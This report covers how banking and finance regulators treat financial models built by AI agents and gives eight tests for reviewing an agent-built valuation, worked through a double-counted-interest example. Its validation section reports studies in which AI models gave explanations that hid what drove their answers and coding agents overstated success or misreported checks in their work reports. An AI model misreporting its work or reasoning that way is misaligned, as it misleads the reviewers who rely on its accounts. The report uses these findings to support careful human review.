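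Banks often buy models, or the data and parameters for them, from vendors that may refuse to reveal their code or methods. The agencies say the same principles apply to these products. A bank should learn what it can about a product's design, development data and performance, then monitor whether its results remain accurate. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to the product. This advice also applies to a model that an agent builds on a vendor's market data, provided the model itself falls within the guidance.

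### Which models and banks the guidance covers

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative "method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. They exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets" and software that follows fixed rules without drawing on such theory.

This does not exclude everything in a spreadsheet. The wording gives spreadsheets as a place where people often find simple arithmetic, and a complex model does not become simple because somebody built it in Excel. The four kinds of model introduced earlier therefore fall on different sides of the line:

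- A statistical risk model is clearly covered.
- A DCF valuation applies financial theory whenever it discounts future cash or estimates the return that investors require, so it is probably covered if it is complex enough. The agencies do not define "complex". The one-line formula in the worked example might not qualify, whereas a ten-year forecast with a discount rate that depends on the firm's value probably would.
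- A debt schedule that follows the terms of a loan agreement is mostly arithmetic and probably falls outside.
- A three-statement model is a borderline case. Accounting rules link the statements, but the forecasts that feed them may come from a statistical or economic method.

Sullivan & Cromwell expects the narrower definition to reduce the number of systems banks have to treat as models. Errors in simple arithmetic can still cause large losses. The guidance would probably not cover an error in a plain debt schedule, such as a missing loan payment, even if a bank relied on the schedule to decide whether a borrower could repay.

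The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30bn in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they use many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is firmer, saying the guidance generally does not apply to banks at or below $30bn unless they have significant exposure to model risk. A small bank could acquire that exposure by using agents to build complex models, even if its assets do not grow.

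No bank has to follow the guidance, whatever its size. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although the FDIC says non-compliance "alone" will not. The extra word matters because a footnote in the guidance preserves the agencies' power to act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. A bank does not break a rule by skipping validation, but examiners can intervene if it then lends recklessly based on a faulty model.

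The protection this offers depends on how readily examiners use the power. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, dated 27 August. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

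### The agent, the model it writes and the analysis it delivers

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models (agentic AI is the regulators' term for agents) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies do not discuss how the guidance applies to an ordinary financial model built by an excluded AI system. The answer below is therefore an interpretation of their wording, which they have not confirmed. It depends on whether the question is about the agent itself, a lasting model that the agent writes or a one-time analysis that it delivers.

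#### The agent

The guidance does not cover the agent. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI, and an agent that runs on a language model is both. The OCC repeats the exclusion in its November 2026 framework for examiners. A bank still has to control the agent, because the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine suitable controls for anything outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell writes that these tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general.

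#### A lasting model that the agent writes

A bank might ask an agent to write a program that estimates each borrower's chance of default from income, debt and payment history, then run the program every month without the agent. The guidance most likely covers this program, because it is a complex method that applies statistical theory to produce estimates, and the definition of a model does not depend on who wrote it. Footnote 3 excludes certain kinds of AI model, but not the other models that they produce. The footnote ends by confirming that the principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models".

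The exclusion for agentic AI probably does not extend to a program that an agent wrote, even if the agent made all the important choices. If it did, a bank could remove any credit model from the guidance by having an agent rewrite it, and the agencies are very unlikely to have intended that.

The boundary is less clear if the agent stays involved. Suppose the program sends each company's annual report to an agent, which scores the company's management from 1 to 10, and the score goes into the default calculation. The calculation is still a traditional model, but one of its inputs comes from an excluded system. A validator would still have good reason to test the scores, because the agencies count input quality as part of a model's inherent risk. If the agent estimates the chance of default itself, no traditional model remains and the exclusion applies to the whole process.

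An agent might also rewrite the program every month, but that would not exempt it from the guidance. The agencies list the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that determine when to validate a model, so frequent rewriting is a reason for more validation.

#### An analysis that the agent delivers once

Much of the guidance fits poorly when a banker asks an agent to value one company, uses the answer in one negotiation and never opens the workbook again. The advice on ongoing monitoring and keeping an inventory of models is written for models that stay in use. The words "method, system, or approach" also suggest something a bank can apply again.

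The definition of a model does not, however, require repeated use. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, so a bank that waited to see whether it would need the model again would validate it too late. Materiality is another reason to include single-use models, since a valuation that supports a $500m takeover matters more than a minor model that runs every day.

On the more convincing reading, the guidance covers a one-off workbook or program if its calculations are complex, apply financial or statistical theory and remain open to inspection. If the agent supplies only a figure, with no separate calculation behind it, the bank has only the output of a system the guidance excludes. Awkwardly, this means the guidance applies less as an agent shows less of its work. A bank can avoid this by requiring agents to deliver every material figure in a workbook or program that someone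 else can run.

One-off analyses may go unvalidated even if the guidance covers them. A validation team usually learns about a model that predicts defaults because the bank has to install and run it, but the team may never hear about a workbook that an agent made for one banker.

### A gap, or room to adapt?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defends the exclusion in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026). She says supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. She wants the new text to apply narrowly to traditional models and basic AI, and expects other risk management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI without discouraging innovation.

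American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece from June, gives a more technical reason. A bank can validate a traditional credit model in advance because its inputs and method are fixed. Vendors update generative AI continuously, and staff use it for tasks its developers never anticipated, so full validation before use is "nearly impossible". The piece warns banks that the exclusion does not spare them scrutiny, because auditors will still trace AI output into their credit models and loss reserves.

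The critical opinion piece in American Banker accepts that the old framework suited language models badly, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Under SR 11-7, a model had a named owner and an independent validator. Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents work in sequence, each using the previous one's output. For example, one agent might extract a company's debt from its filings, a second build the valuation and a third write the memo for the credit committee. If the first agent misses $10m of leases, the valuation and the memo will both be wrong, even though the other two agents did their jobs correctly. On the reading above, the guidance covers only the valuation model in this chain.

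Both sides are mainly arguing about the agent. The case against validating an agent in advance is strong, because a bank cannot test every request staff might make or every update a vendor might release. The case is much weaker for a finished model, because a workbook stays the same until somebody edits it or its data changes, so a reviewer can test it like any other workbook. The critics' concern also applies less to a lasting model, which the guidance probably still covers, than to the data that agents gather and the summaries and one-off figures they produce around it.

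Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have some of the tools they need, even without new rules.

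### What regulators have done since April

When they issued the guidance, the agencies also promised a request for information on model risk, particularly from generative and agentic AI. Such a request creates no new duties but asks banks and others for evidence before the agencies decide whether to act. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), published by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, welcomes the plan and describes the exclusion as an opportunity for the industry to contribute.

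The agencies said the request would come "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared. More than seven months later, on 2 December, the OCC's list of bulletins had none announcing it. The list does include proposed guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies, which the OCC published in September and whose comment period it extended. The final version could matter to banks that buy their agents from a vendor.

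Meanwhile, examiners have been asking about AI directly. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes the questions on the basis of three unnamed sources. The OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending and checks on customers' identities. Examiners wanted to know:

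- whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits
- what human oversight the bank had, and who had the authority to shut a system down
- whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards
- how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach.

One source said AI was now coming up in every bank examination. The sources also said regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

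By October, three top US regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI or used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

These questions are mostly about what an AI system can access and who can stop it, which matters for security but is a poor test of a financial model. An agent could fail to subtract debt from a valuation even at a bank with an excellent shutdown procedure and strict limits on data. The June report does say that regulators were also relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' use of AI. This is easy to reconcile with footnote 3 when the AI is a conventional credit model, but harder when it is an agent.

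Smaller banks may face more specific questions from their state regulators. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners can use. Many of these banks are well below the $30bn level at which the federal agencies expect their guidance to matter most.

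## What do other regulators and the rest of finance require?

British and Canadian regulators define a financial model more broadly than US regulators do, so their rules probably cover AI agents as well as the models agents build. Singapore's new guidelines cover agents by name. In deals, company planning and investment advice, hardly any rules require independent testing of a model before anyone acts on it. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note on the US bank guidance, calls approaches to model and AI risk around the world "increasingly divergent".

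### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its expectations for models in 2023. They took effect in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, contains five principles:

1. Identify every model, list it in an inventory and rank it by risk.
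2. Make the board responsible, and put a named senior manager in charge.
3. Set standards for building, testing and using models.
4. Have people who did not develop a model validate it.
5. Have a procedure for models that perform badly, such as limiting their use.

The principles in SS1/23 apply only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have "internal model approval", which is permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. They don't cover firms that use standard formulas instead, or insurers, credit unions and the UK branches of foreign banks. A small British lender without this approval can therefore rely on an agent-built credit model without having to follow the principles.

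For the firms they cover, the UK rules define a model as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input into output. The output may be qualitative, such as a rating. The US definition covers only complex methods that produce numerical estimates. The one-line valuation in the first section might be too simple to count as a model in the US, but it would count in the UK because it applies financial theory.

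A plain debt schedule probably doesn't count as a model under either country's rules. But the British regulator still expects documented controls on such calculations, and asks firms to consider applying its principles for models to those that are complex and matter to a decision. A schedule with a missing loan payment is therefore less likely to go entirely unchecked in the UK.

The principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) apply "regardless of technology", according to the official summary, so they cover a model written by an agent. They probably also cover the agent itself when it supplies a figure or rating for a decision, since a language model uses statistical techniques to turn input into output. The regulator has not confirmed this reading.

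Firms that use agents would find some of the expectations hard to meet. The regulator sees more risk in a model whose results are hard to reproduce, and two runs of the same agent can give different results. The regulator also expects a firm to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the firm's own standards, which is difficult when the vendor keeps updating the model.

SS1/23 sets supervisory expectations and is not law. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes two small changes that the regulator made in April 2026, neither of which mentions agents. The regulator clarified that meeting SS1/23's principles is not a condition for internal model approval. It also told firms with that approval to assess their stress-test models, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, against SS1/23. Other firms still use an older set of principles for stress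 tests.

#### What the regulator told 21 firms about AI

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) discussed AI with chief risk officers from 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025 (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), cover AI and machine-learning models and do not mention agents, but several of their warnings also apply to agent-built models.

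Some firms had rated AI models as less complex than their own policies allowed. The regulator added that a technique can be low-risk in one model but much riskier when a firm uses it across many portfolios or countries. A bank whose staff ask the same agent for hundreds of small models could run this risk without any single model attracting attention. Small changes can also add up, so the regulator suggested that firms track them together. If an agent adjusts a model every week, each edit may look too minor to trigger a review, even though the model is very different after a year.

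The regulator also warned about tools that estimate how much each input contributes to a model's result. Firms commonly use these tools to explain AI models, but the tools assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of financial data. Income and house price, for example, tend to rise together. In the regulator's test, some rankings placed the 35th most important variable second. An agent can easily add such a ranking to its report, but a reviewer should not accept it as proof that the model works as described.

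The regulator also said checking performance every six months may not be often enough for models that adjust themselves. It suggested keeping an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, having a way to switch the AI model off.

The slides present these points as "current thinking", but the Bank of England (2026) later described them as observations on firms' compliance with SS1/23, which gives them more weight. More guidance may follow. Breeden and Woods (2026), two of the Bank's deputy governors, wrote to ministers in April that they intended to build on the principles during 2026. They also reported that most participants in separate industry discussions saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

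### Canada

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), comes closest to covering everything an agent does. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all of Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies.

OSFI defines a model as an application of "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI/ML methods" that processes input data to generate results. The law firm DWW notes that the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. According to Munipalle's letter on *Guideline E-23*, companies asked OSFI to narrow the new definition, but OSFI deliberately kept the wording broad.

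An agent fits this definition, although OSFI does not use the word "agent". OSFI suggests autonomy as one factor in rating a model's risk, and it applies the same principles to generative AI as to traditional models. Some companies asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left the rating to each institution. A model with negligible risk does not need the full set of controls.

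A model that an agent writes is also covered, even if someone uses it only once. Companies had asked for relief from the deployment rules because many of their models produce a single output. Munipalle reports that OSFI refused, warning that such models may be riskier than expected because they run outside the controlled systems that banks use for everyday work. US guidance does not make clear whether a valuation for one negotiation counts as a model. In Canada it will count, and its risk rating will determine how much review it needs.

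OSFI also agreed with a comment that "automated development processes" used to build models should undergo independent review in proportion to their risk. An agent that writes a credit model fits this description, so a Canadian bank may have to review both the finished model and the agent that built it.

The review has to be independent of development, but the bank can use its own staff. The bank may also allow limited use for specific purposes before validation is complete, provided it has a policy for exceptions. OSFI did not grant the grace period that companies wanted for validating vendors' updates after installing them. Validating updates first could be the hardest requirement to meet for agents. If a vendor changes the AI model behind an agent overnight, the bank has to decide how much to retest before staff rely on it.

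### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026 after a public consultation. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes generative AI and agents.

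Institutions should meet the MAS guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the life of an AI system, and the skills and technology to support them, by 7 October 2028. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), institutions are also accountable for AI that outside companies develop or run for them. An investment firm in Singapore is therefore responsible for an agent's work even if a vendor supplies the agent.

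The MAS guidelines set expectations and, like those in the UK and Canada, let institutions adapt them to their own level of risk. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agentic AI.

Singapore's guidelines cover the AI agent itself, which the US guidance, SR 26-2, leaves out, although SR 26-2 probably covers many of the models the agent writes. A finished workbook with ordinary formulas is not AI, so Singapore's guidelines would apply to it mainly as the product of an AI system that the institution has to control. That link weakens if an analyst keeps using the workbook for two years without the agent.

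### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, with fines for breaches, but it applies to only a small part of financial modelling. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to judge the creditworthiness of individuals or give them a credit score. Lending to companies is outside this category, so the Act would not treat the $102.9m valuation in the first section as high-risk even if a bank relied on it to approve a $60m loan.

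The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An agent that scores loan applicants would fall into the high-risk category. If an agent instead writes a scoring program, that program would be high-risk only if it is also an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers how to produce its output. A machine-learning model trained on past loans meets this test, but a fixed list of rules, such as "reject anyone with two missed payments", normally does not.

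Agents complicate this distinction. A recital, which helps to interpret the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". A lender cannot rely on that wording if an agent chose the rules, but the program might still be outside the Act because it infers nothing.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The provider of a credit-scoring system normally assesses its own compliance, and the Act does not require an independent person to validate the model. A bank that has an agent build such a system for its own use under its own name is the provider.

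### US state bank examiners

US state regulators have taken a less formal approach. In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published an AI playbook. It is optional for examiners, as Pape reports, and creates no new duty for banks. Banks could still decide to keep documents about their agents if they expect examiners to ask for them.

### Deal valuations

No general rule requires a company or its bank to have a valuation independently validated before using it to negotiate a deal. A buyer can ask an AI agent to value a target, read the summary and make an offer the same afternoon.

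Some rules apply when shareholders will rely on the work. In the US, a board considering a takeover often asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the price is financially fair. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires firms that issue these opinions to have written procedures for approving them, including a way to decide whether the valuation methods are appropriate. If a firm uses a fairness committee, people outside the deal team must review and approve the opinion. But the firm decides which deals go to a committee, so the rule does not guarantee an independent review of every opinion.

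The UK's Takeover Code generally requires reports from accountants and financial advisers when a target company publishes a profit forecast during a bid. The accountants check whether the company compiled the forecast properly from its stated assumptions. They would probably catch a formula that uses the wrong growth rate, but they do not promise that the growth will happen.

A professional body or a client's contract may also require professional valuers to follow the International Valuation Standards. Under these standards, a model cannot produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement, so an agent's workbook alone would not be enough.

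In many deals, only a contract requires anyone to have the model checked. Lenders to large infrastructure projects commonly refuse to release money until an outside firm has audited the financial model. The contract usually specifies who may rely on that audit and limits how much the auditor has to pay if it misses an error. A buyer whose contract doesn't require an audit has to arrange its own review.

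### Company forecasts and accounts

Companies can use an unvalidated model for an internal budget or cash forecast without breaking a validation rule. If the forecast is wrong, they may hire too many people or run out of cash.

A company that publishes a forecast takes on legal risk but has no duty to have anyone validate the model behind it. US law protects listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Companies therefore have a much stronger incentive to write careful warnings than to test their formulas.

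Models behind the published accounts receive more scrutiny. Suppose a company bought a business for $200m and uses a DCF valuation to show that it is still worth that much. If an agent overstated the value, the company might fail to record a large loss. International and US auditing standards give the auditor three ways to test such an estimate, which it can combine:

- examine how the company made the estimate, including its method, data and assumptions
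- produce an independent estimate and compare the two
- look at later events, such as a sale of the business soon after the year ended.

An audit is the closest most companies come to mandatory independent validation. But auditors concentrate on figures large enough to mislead readers of the accounts, and they give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, not on the model. A clean audit opinion therefore does not mean that a workbook used for the accounts is safe to use for another decision. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks under SS1/23 to give their audit committee a yearly report on how well they manage the models behind their accounts, which the external auditor can use.

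### Investment advice

US brokers have to supervise their staff and keep records, whatever tools they use. In 2024, FINRA confirmed in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. For example, those rules require a share-price target in a research report to have a reasonable basis and a clear explanation of the valuation method, so an analyst who cannot explain how an agent reached a target should not publish it.

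Investment advisers, who manage money or recommend investments for a fee, owe their clients a duty of care and must keep many of their records for five years. Records help an investigator reconstruct a mistake but do not prevent it. Neither of these general duties requires an independent person to validate the model behind the advice.

Firms can still pay heavily when an untested model fails. In 2018, several Transamerica companies agreed to pay $97m to settle a case with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An inexperienced junior analyst had built the investment models alone, and they contained many errors. The commission acted because the companies had misled investors about models that did not work as promised. The same reasoning would apply if an agent had written the formulas, because the firm makes the promises to investors.

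### Insurance

Insurance rules range from some of the strictest to some of the loosest. Under Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances, an insurer permitted to calculate its capital with its own model must have the model validated by people independent of its development. The UK has kept similar rules, so insurers' capital models are still checked there even though SS1/23 does not cover insurers. These rules apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

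US actuaries, who estimate insurers' future claims, follow Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 for models. They must understand the model, test it where appropriate and reduce the risk that errors mislead its users. The standard mentions review by another professional but does not require it. An actuary who relies on a model built by someone else should understand its purpose, main sensitivities and limits. If an agent built the model and left no record of its choices, the actuary may have to work these out from the formulas.

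Many US states have also adopted a bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which insurers should have a written programme for governing AI that affects consumers, including validation and testing. The bulletin is guidance on how to comply with existing law. It would cover an agent that sets prices for policyholders but not one that forecasts the insurer's office costs.

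### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who it binds | Does it cover agents? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK SS1/23 | Banks, building societies and some investment firms with internal model approval | Probably; it also covers models they write | Supervisory expectations |
| Canada's E-23, from May 2027 | Federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | Yes, and models they write | Supervisory guideline |
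| Singapore's AI guidelines, from October 2027 | All financial institutions | Yes, by name; ordinary workbooks only indirectly | Supervisory expectations |
| EU AI Act on credit scoring, from December 2027 | Providers and users of AI that scores individuals | Yes, if they score people; models they write only if these are AI systems | Law, with fines |
| US state examiners' AI playbook | No one; examiners may use it at state-supervised banks | It concerns AI in general | None of its own |
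| US securities rules | Brokers and investment advisers | Yes, as tools the firm is responsible for | Binding rules |
| Auditing standards | Auditors of company accounts | Only through models behind important figures | Binding on auditors |
| Solvency II | EU insurers with approved capital models | It covers the capital model, whoever wrote it | Law |
| US actuarial standard No. 56 | Actuaries | It covers models that actuaries use | Professional discipline |
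| Contracts | The parties that sign them | If the terms include them | Enforceable in court |

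## How can a reviewer test a model that an agent has built?

A reviewer can run every arithmetic check on an agent-built model and still approve a wrong figure. Most failures by the strongest agents come from misreadings and misjudgements, which reviewers usually find only by comparing the workbook with outside sources, such as the request, the source documents or market prices. Checking one workbook also doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes. To measure that, a bank has to test the agent on many tasks and repeat the tests whenever the agent changes.

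### What validation becomes when the builder is an agent

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator would normally ask the builder to explain the main choices, but the reason an agent gives may not be what determined the choice. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts experiments in which hints influenced AI models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both are old models, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports similar gaps in tests without planted hints. One prompt contradicted the historical record of President Wilson's neutrality. In 27 of 30 runs, the model's written reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. In the other three, it stated his neutrality as fact without mentioning the conflict with the prompt.

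Agents can also misreport what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the false claims in agents' reports overstated success, and 6.2% misreported the results of checks. These percentages do not show how common false claims are. The study also found that an agent may make real edits and run real checks but still describe them inaccurately.

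A reviewer should therefore judge the choice itself and give the agent's explanation little weight. Schnoor's list of 100 questions for modellers includes how the builder derived the assumptions and whether they are reasonable and defensible. A reviewer can judge whether they are reasonable without trusting the agent. The reviewer can also test a stated reason by experiment. If the agent says it chose 2% growth because the source file forecasts 2% inflation, the reviewer can change the forecast to 3% and rerun the request several times. If growth stays at 2%, inflation was probably not the reason.

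Outcomes analysis reveals little about a single valuation, but a bank can compare forecasts with outcomes across many of the agent's models. Suppose an agent forecasts next year's cash flow for 50 companies, and each forecast is typically 10% too high or too low. If the misses are independent, their average should be within about 3% of zero (2 × 10%/√50 ≈ 2.8%). An average overestimate of 5% would suggest that the agent is too optimistic, unless a recession hit all 50 companies at once. The bank could also have the agent value companies as of a past date and compare the forecasts with what followed. But the AI model may have learned the outcomes in training, so a good result would prove little.

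Ongoing monitoring also shifts from the workbook to the agent, which changes with each update to its AI model, harness or data connectors. A workbook that nobody will open again needs no monitoring, but if staff do reuse it, an old error can cause damage years later. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, including one in which a dormant error led taxpayers in Gallatin County to overpay by $8.5m.

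### A wrong valuation that looks right

The valuation from the first section can show what each test finds. Suppose the company's forecast for next year has a line for cash flow before interest, $10m, and another for cash flow after $2m of interest, $8m. An agent that has to value the equity picks the $8m. It keeps the 9% discount rate and 2% growth, then subtracts the $40m of debt:

Value of the equity = 8/(0.09 − 0.02) − 40 = 114.3 − 40 = $74.3m

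The correct figure is $102.9m, so the agent's is 28% too low. The agent deducted the same debt twice, first by removing the interest from the cash flow and then by subtracting the $40m. The $28.6m gap is the present value of the interest payments, $2m/(0.09 − 0.02).

An analyst can start from cash flow after interest, but then has to discount it at the return that shareholders alone require and not subtract debt from the result. The agent has mixed the two methods. Each number in its workbook is real, and each step is standard in one method or the other.

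### Eight tests in a working order

The tests below start with the question the model is meant to answer, move to its inputs and mechanics, and end by comparing the model with information outside the workbook. A reviewer who finds a serious fault early can send the workbook back without running the remaining tests.

| Test | Catches | Misses | Finds the double-counted interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
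| 1. Restate the request | Misread instructions | Errors in carrying them out | Only if the restatement specifies "before interest" |
| 2. Trace inputs to sources | Wrong figure, period, unit or sign | Wrong sources; inputs the agent left out | Yes |
| 3. Look for typed-in numbers | Figures that no longer update; forced balances | Live formulas that use the wrong method | No |
| 4. Recalculate | Broken formulas and outdated results | Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs | No |
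| 5. Check balances | Missing or one-sided entries | Errors that affect both sides equally | No |
| 6. Push inputs to extremes | Missing links and limits | Errors that behave normally | Only if interest depends on debt in the model |
| 7. Rebuild the key figure | Errors of method and structure | Errors that the rebuild repeats | Only if the rebuild starts from the source |
| 8. Compare with a benchmark | Large errors of any kind | Errors smaller than the benchmark's range | Depends on the range |

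Before opening the workbook, the reviewer writes down what the request asks for, including the date, the units and the meaning of any ambiguous term. The reviewer then reads the formulas and writes down what the workbook calculates. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for reading the formulas because it will reflect the agent's interpretation of the request. Both descriptions need to be specific, since a loose one such as "next year's cash flow, discounted, less debt" can fit both a correct valuation and a faulty one.

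It helps if someone other than the requester checks the request for ambiguity, since people rarely notice it in their own instructions. ICAEW also suggests giving the AI the same request in slightly different words and comparing the outputs. If one wording gives $102.9m and another gives $74.3m, the request probably didn't specify which cash flow to use.

**A reviewer can trace each input to its source.** On MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues require a source precise enough for a reviewer to check, such as a page in a company filing. An assumption without an outside source needs a label that identifies it as a judgement and gives an owner and a date. In Claude Code, Fable 5.1 cites a source for almost every input, while Kimi K3 often gives none.

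In the faulty valuation, the 8.0 in the workbook matches an 8.0 in the company's forecast, so a reviewer who compares only the numbers will accept the figure. A reviewer can find the error by reading the label next to the source figure, "cash flow after interest", and noticing that the workbook then subtracts debt.

Small input errors can be expensive. Thorne and Collins count 19 failures that began with someone entering or copying a value wrongly. In 1995, an accountant at Fidelity left the minus sign off a $1.3bn loss, which changed the fund's estimated payout by about $2.6bn. In 2024, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it had lost about $92m because of one wrong date.

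If the agent left something out, there is no cell to trace. The reviewer should therefore also go down the company's balance sheet and look for each loan, lease and pension obligation in the model.

**A reviewer can look for typed-in numbers where formulas belong.** ICAEW calls these hardcoded values "dead numbers". Excel's Go To Special command can select every cell that contains a typed value, but it won't find a number inside a formula. The ICAEW code allows 24 in a formula for the hours in a day but not for a number of staff. Summary sheets deserve particular attention. On one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced a summary with 61 typed values and no formulas, so it would keep showing the old results after any change.

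The reviewer should also compare formulas across each row. ICAEW says AI is "notorious" for changing them partway through a forecast. It is also worth searching for hidden sheets and links to other files. Schnoor once asked an AI tool about such links and got a wrong answer, and the tool acknowledged the error when he pointed the links out. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents rarely hide anything, so this search usually takes little time.

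Software can do part of this work, but the older evidence on it is mixed. *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) reports that the best tools detected over 80% of the errors in a test, though they were weaker at finding omissions. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) tested two tools on 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that students had made naturally, and judged both "almost useless". They argue that errors planted by researchers tend to be simpler than real ones, and that a planning mistake leaves less trace in a spreadsheet than a typing slip. Choosing the wrong cash flow is a planning mistake. This test finds nothing wrong with the $8m because it is in the input sheet, where typed numbers belong.

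The reviewer should recalculate the whole model, because a workbook can display results that its formulas no longer produce. Some files in MBABench-2.0 showed #NAME? errors only after recalculation. The reviewer should also check that Excel is set to calculate automatically and work through a few important formulas by hand. For a model in Python, the reviewer should run the code from the original data in a fresh session. If the discount rate depends on the equity value, the reviewer should confirm that the equity value used to set the rate matches the one the model produces. The faulty valuation passes recalculation because its arithmetic is correct (8/0.07 − 40 = 74.3).

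**A reviewer can check that the model balances.** Assets should equal liabilities plus equity, and each period should open with the previous period's closing cash. ICAEW advises testing this in every forecast period, since a check may work only in the first year. It also warns about plugs, which are figures worked backwards to force a balance. In the faulty valuation, debt plus equity will always equal the value of the firm (40 + 74.3 = 114.3), because the agent calculated the equity by subtracting the debt from that value.

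**The reviewer pushes inputs to extremes** by repeating the prediction test from the first section with large changes. Poeltl and colleagues suggest, for example, tripling the useful life of an asset. On one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash's valuation produced errors once pre-tax income fell to zero, because a formula divided by that income. ICAEW's checklist also lists business limits that a forecast can break without any Excel error, such as selling more than the factory can make or repaying more than the company owes.

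Raising the debt from $40m to $50m should again lower the equity by exactly $10m. The faulty model passes this test if the $8m cash flow is a typed input. If the model instead calculates interest as 5% of the debt, cash flow falls to $7.5m, the firm's value drops to $107.1m and the equity falls by $17.1m, which exposes the error.

**A reviewer can rebuild the key figure independently.** Aurigemma and Panko point out that a second spreadsheet may be the only way to know what a complex one should produce. A rough version is often enough to find a large error. For a ten-year valuation, the one-line formula with a sensible growth rate gives a figure to compare with the model's. The rebuild has to start from the source documents, because a reviewer who takes the $8m from the agent's input sheet will also get $74.3m and wrongly conclude that the model is right. A second agent may misread the documents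 in the same way as the first.

**A reviewer can compare the model's result with an outside benchmark.** For a valuation, the benchmark is often a multiple, the firm's value divided by its cash flow. Suppose similar listed firms are worth 13 to 16 times next year's cash flow before interest. The faulty model values the firm at $114.3m, which is suspiciously low at 11.4 times the correct cash flow of $10m. With a wider range of 11 to 17, the reviewer would miss the error. The reviewer would also miss it by using the workbook's cash flow of $8m, because $114.3m is 14.3 times that figure, the same multiple that the correct model gives ($142.9m/$10m). The cash flow used in the comparison must therefore also come from outside the workbook.

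### Checks that cannot fail

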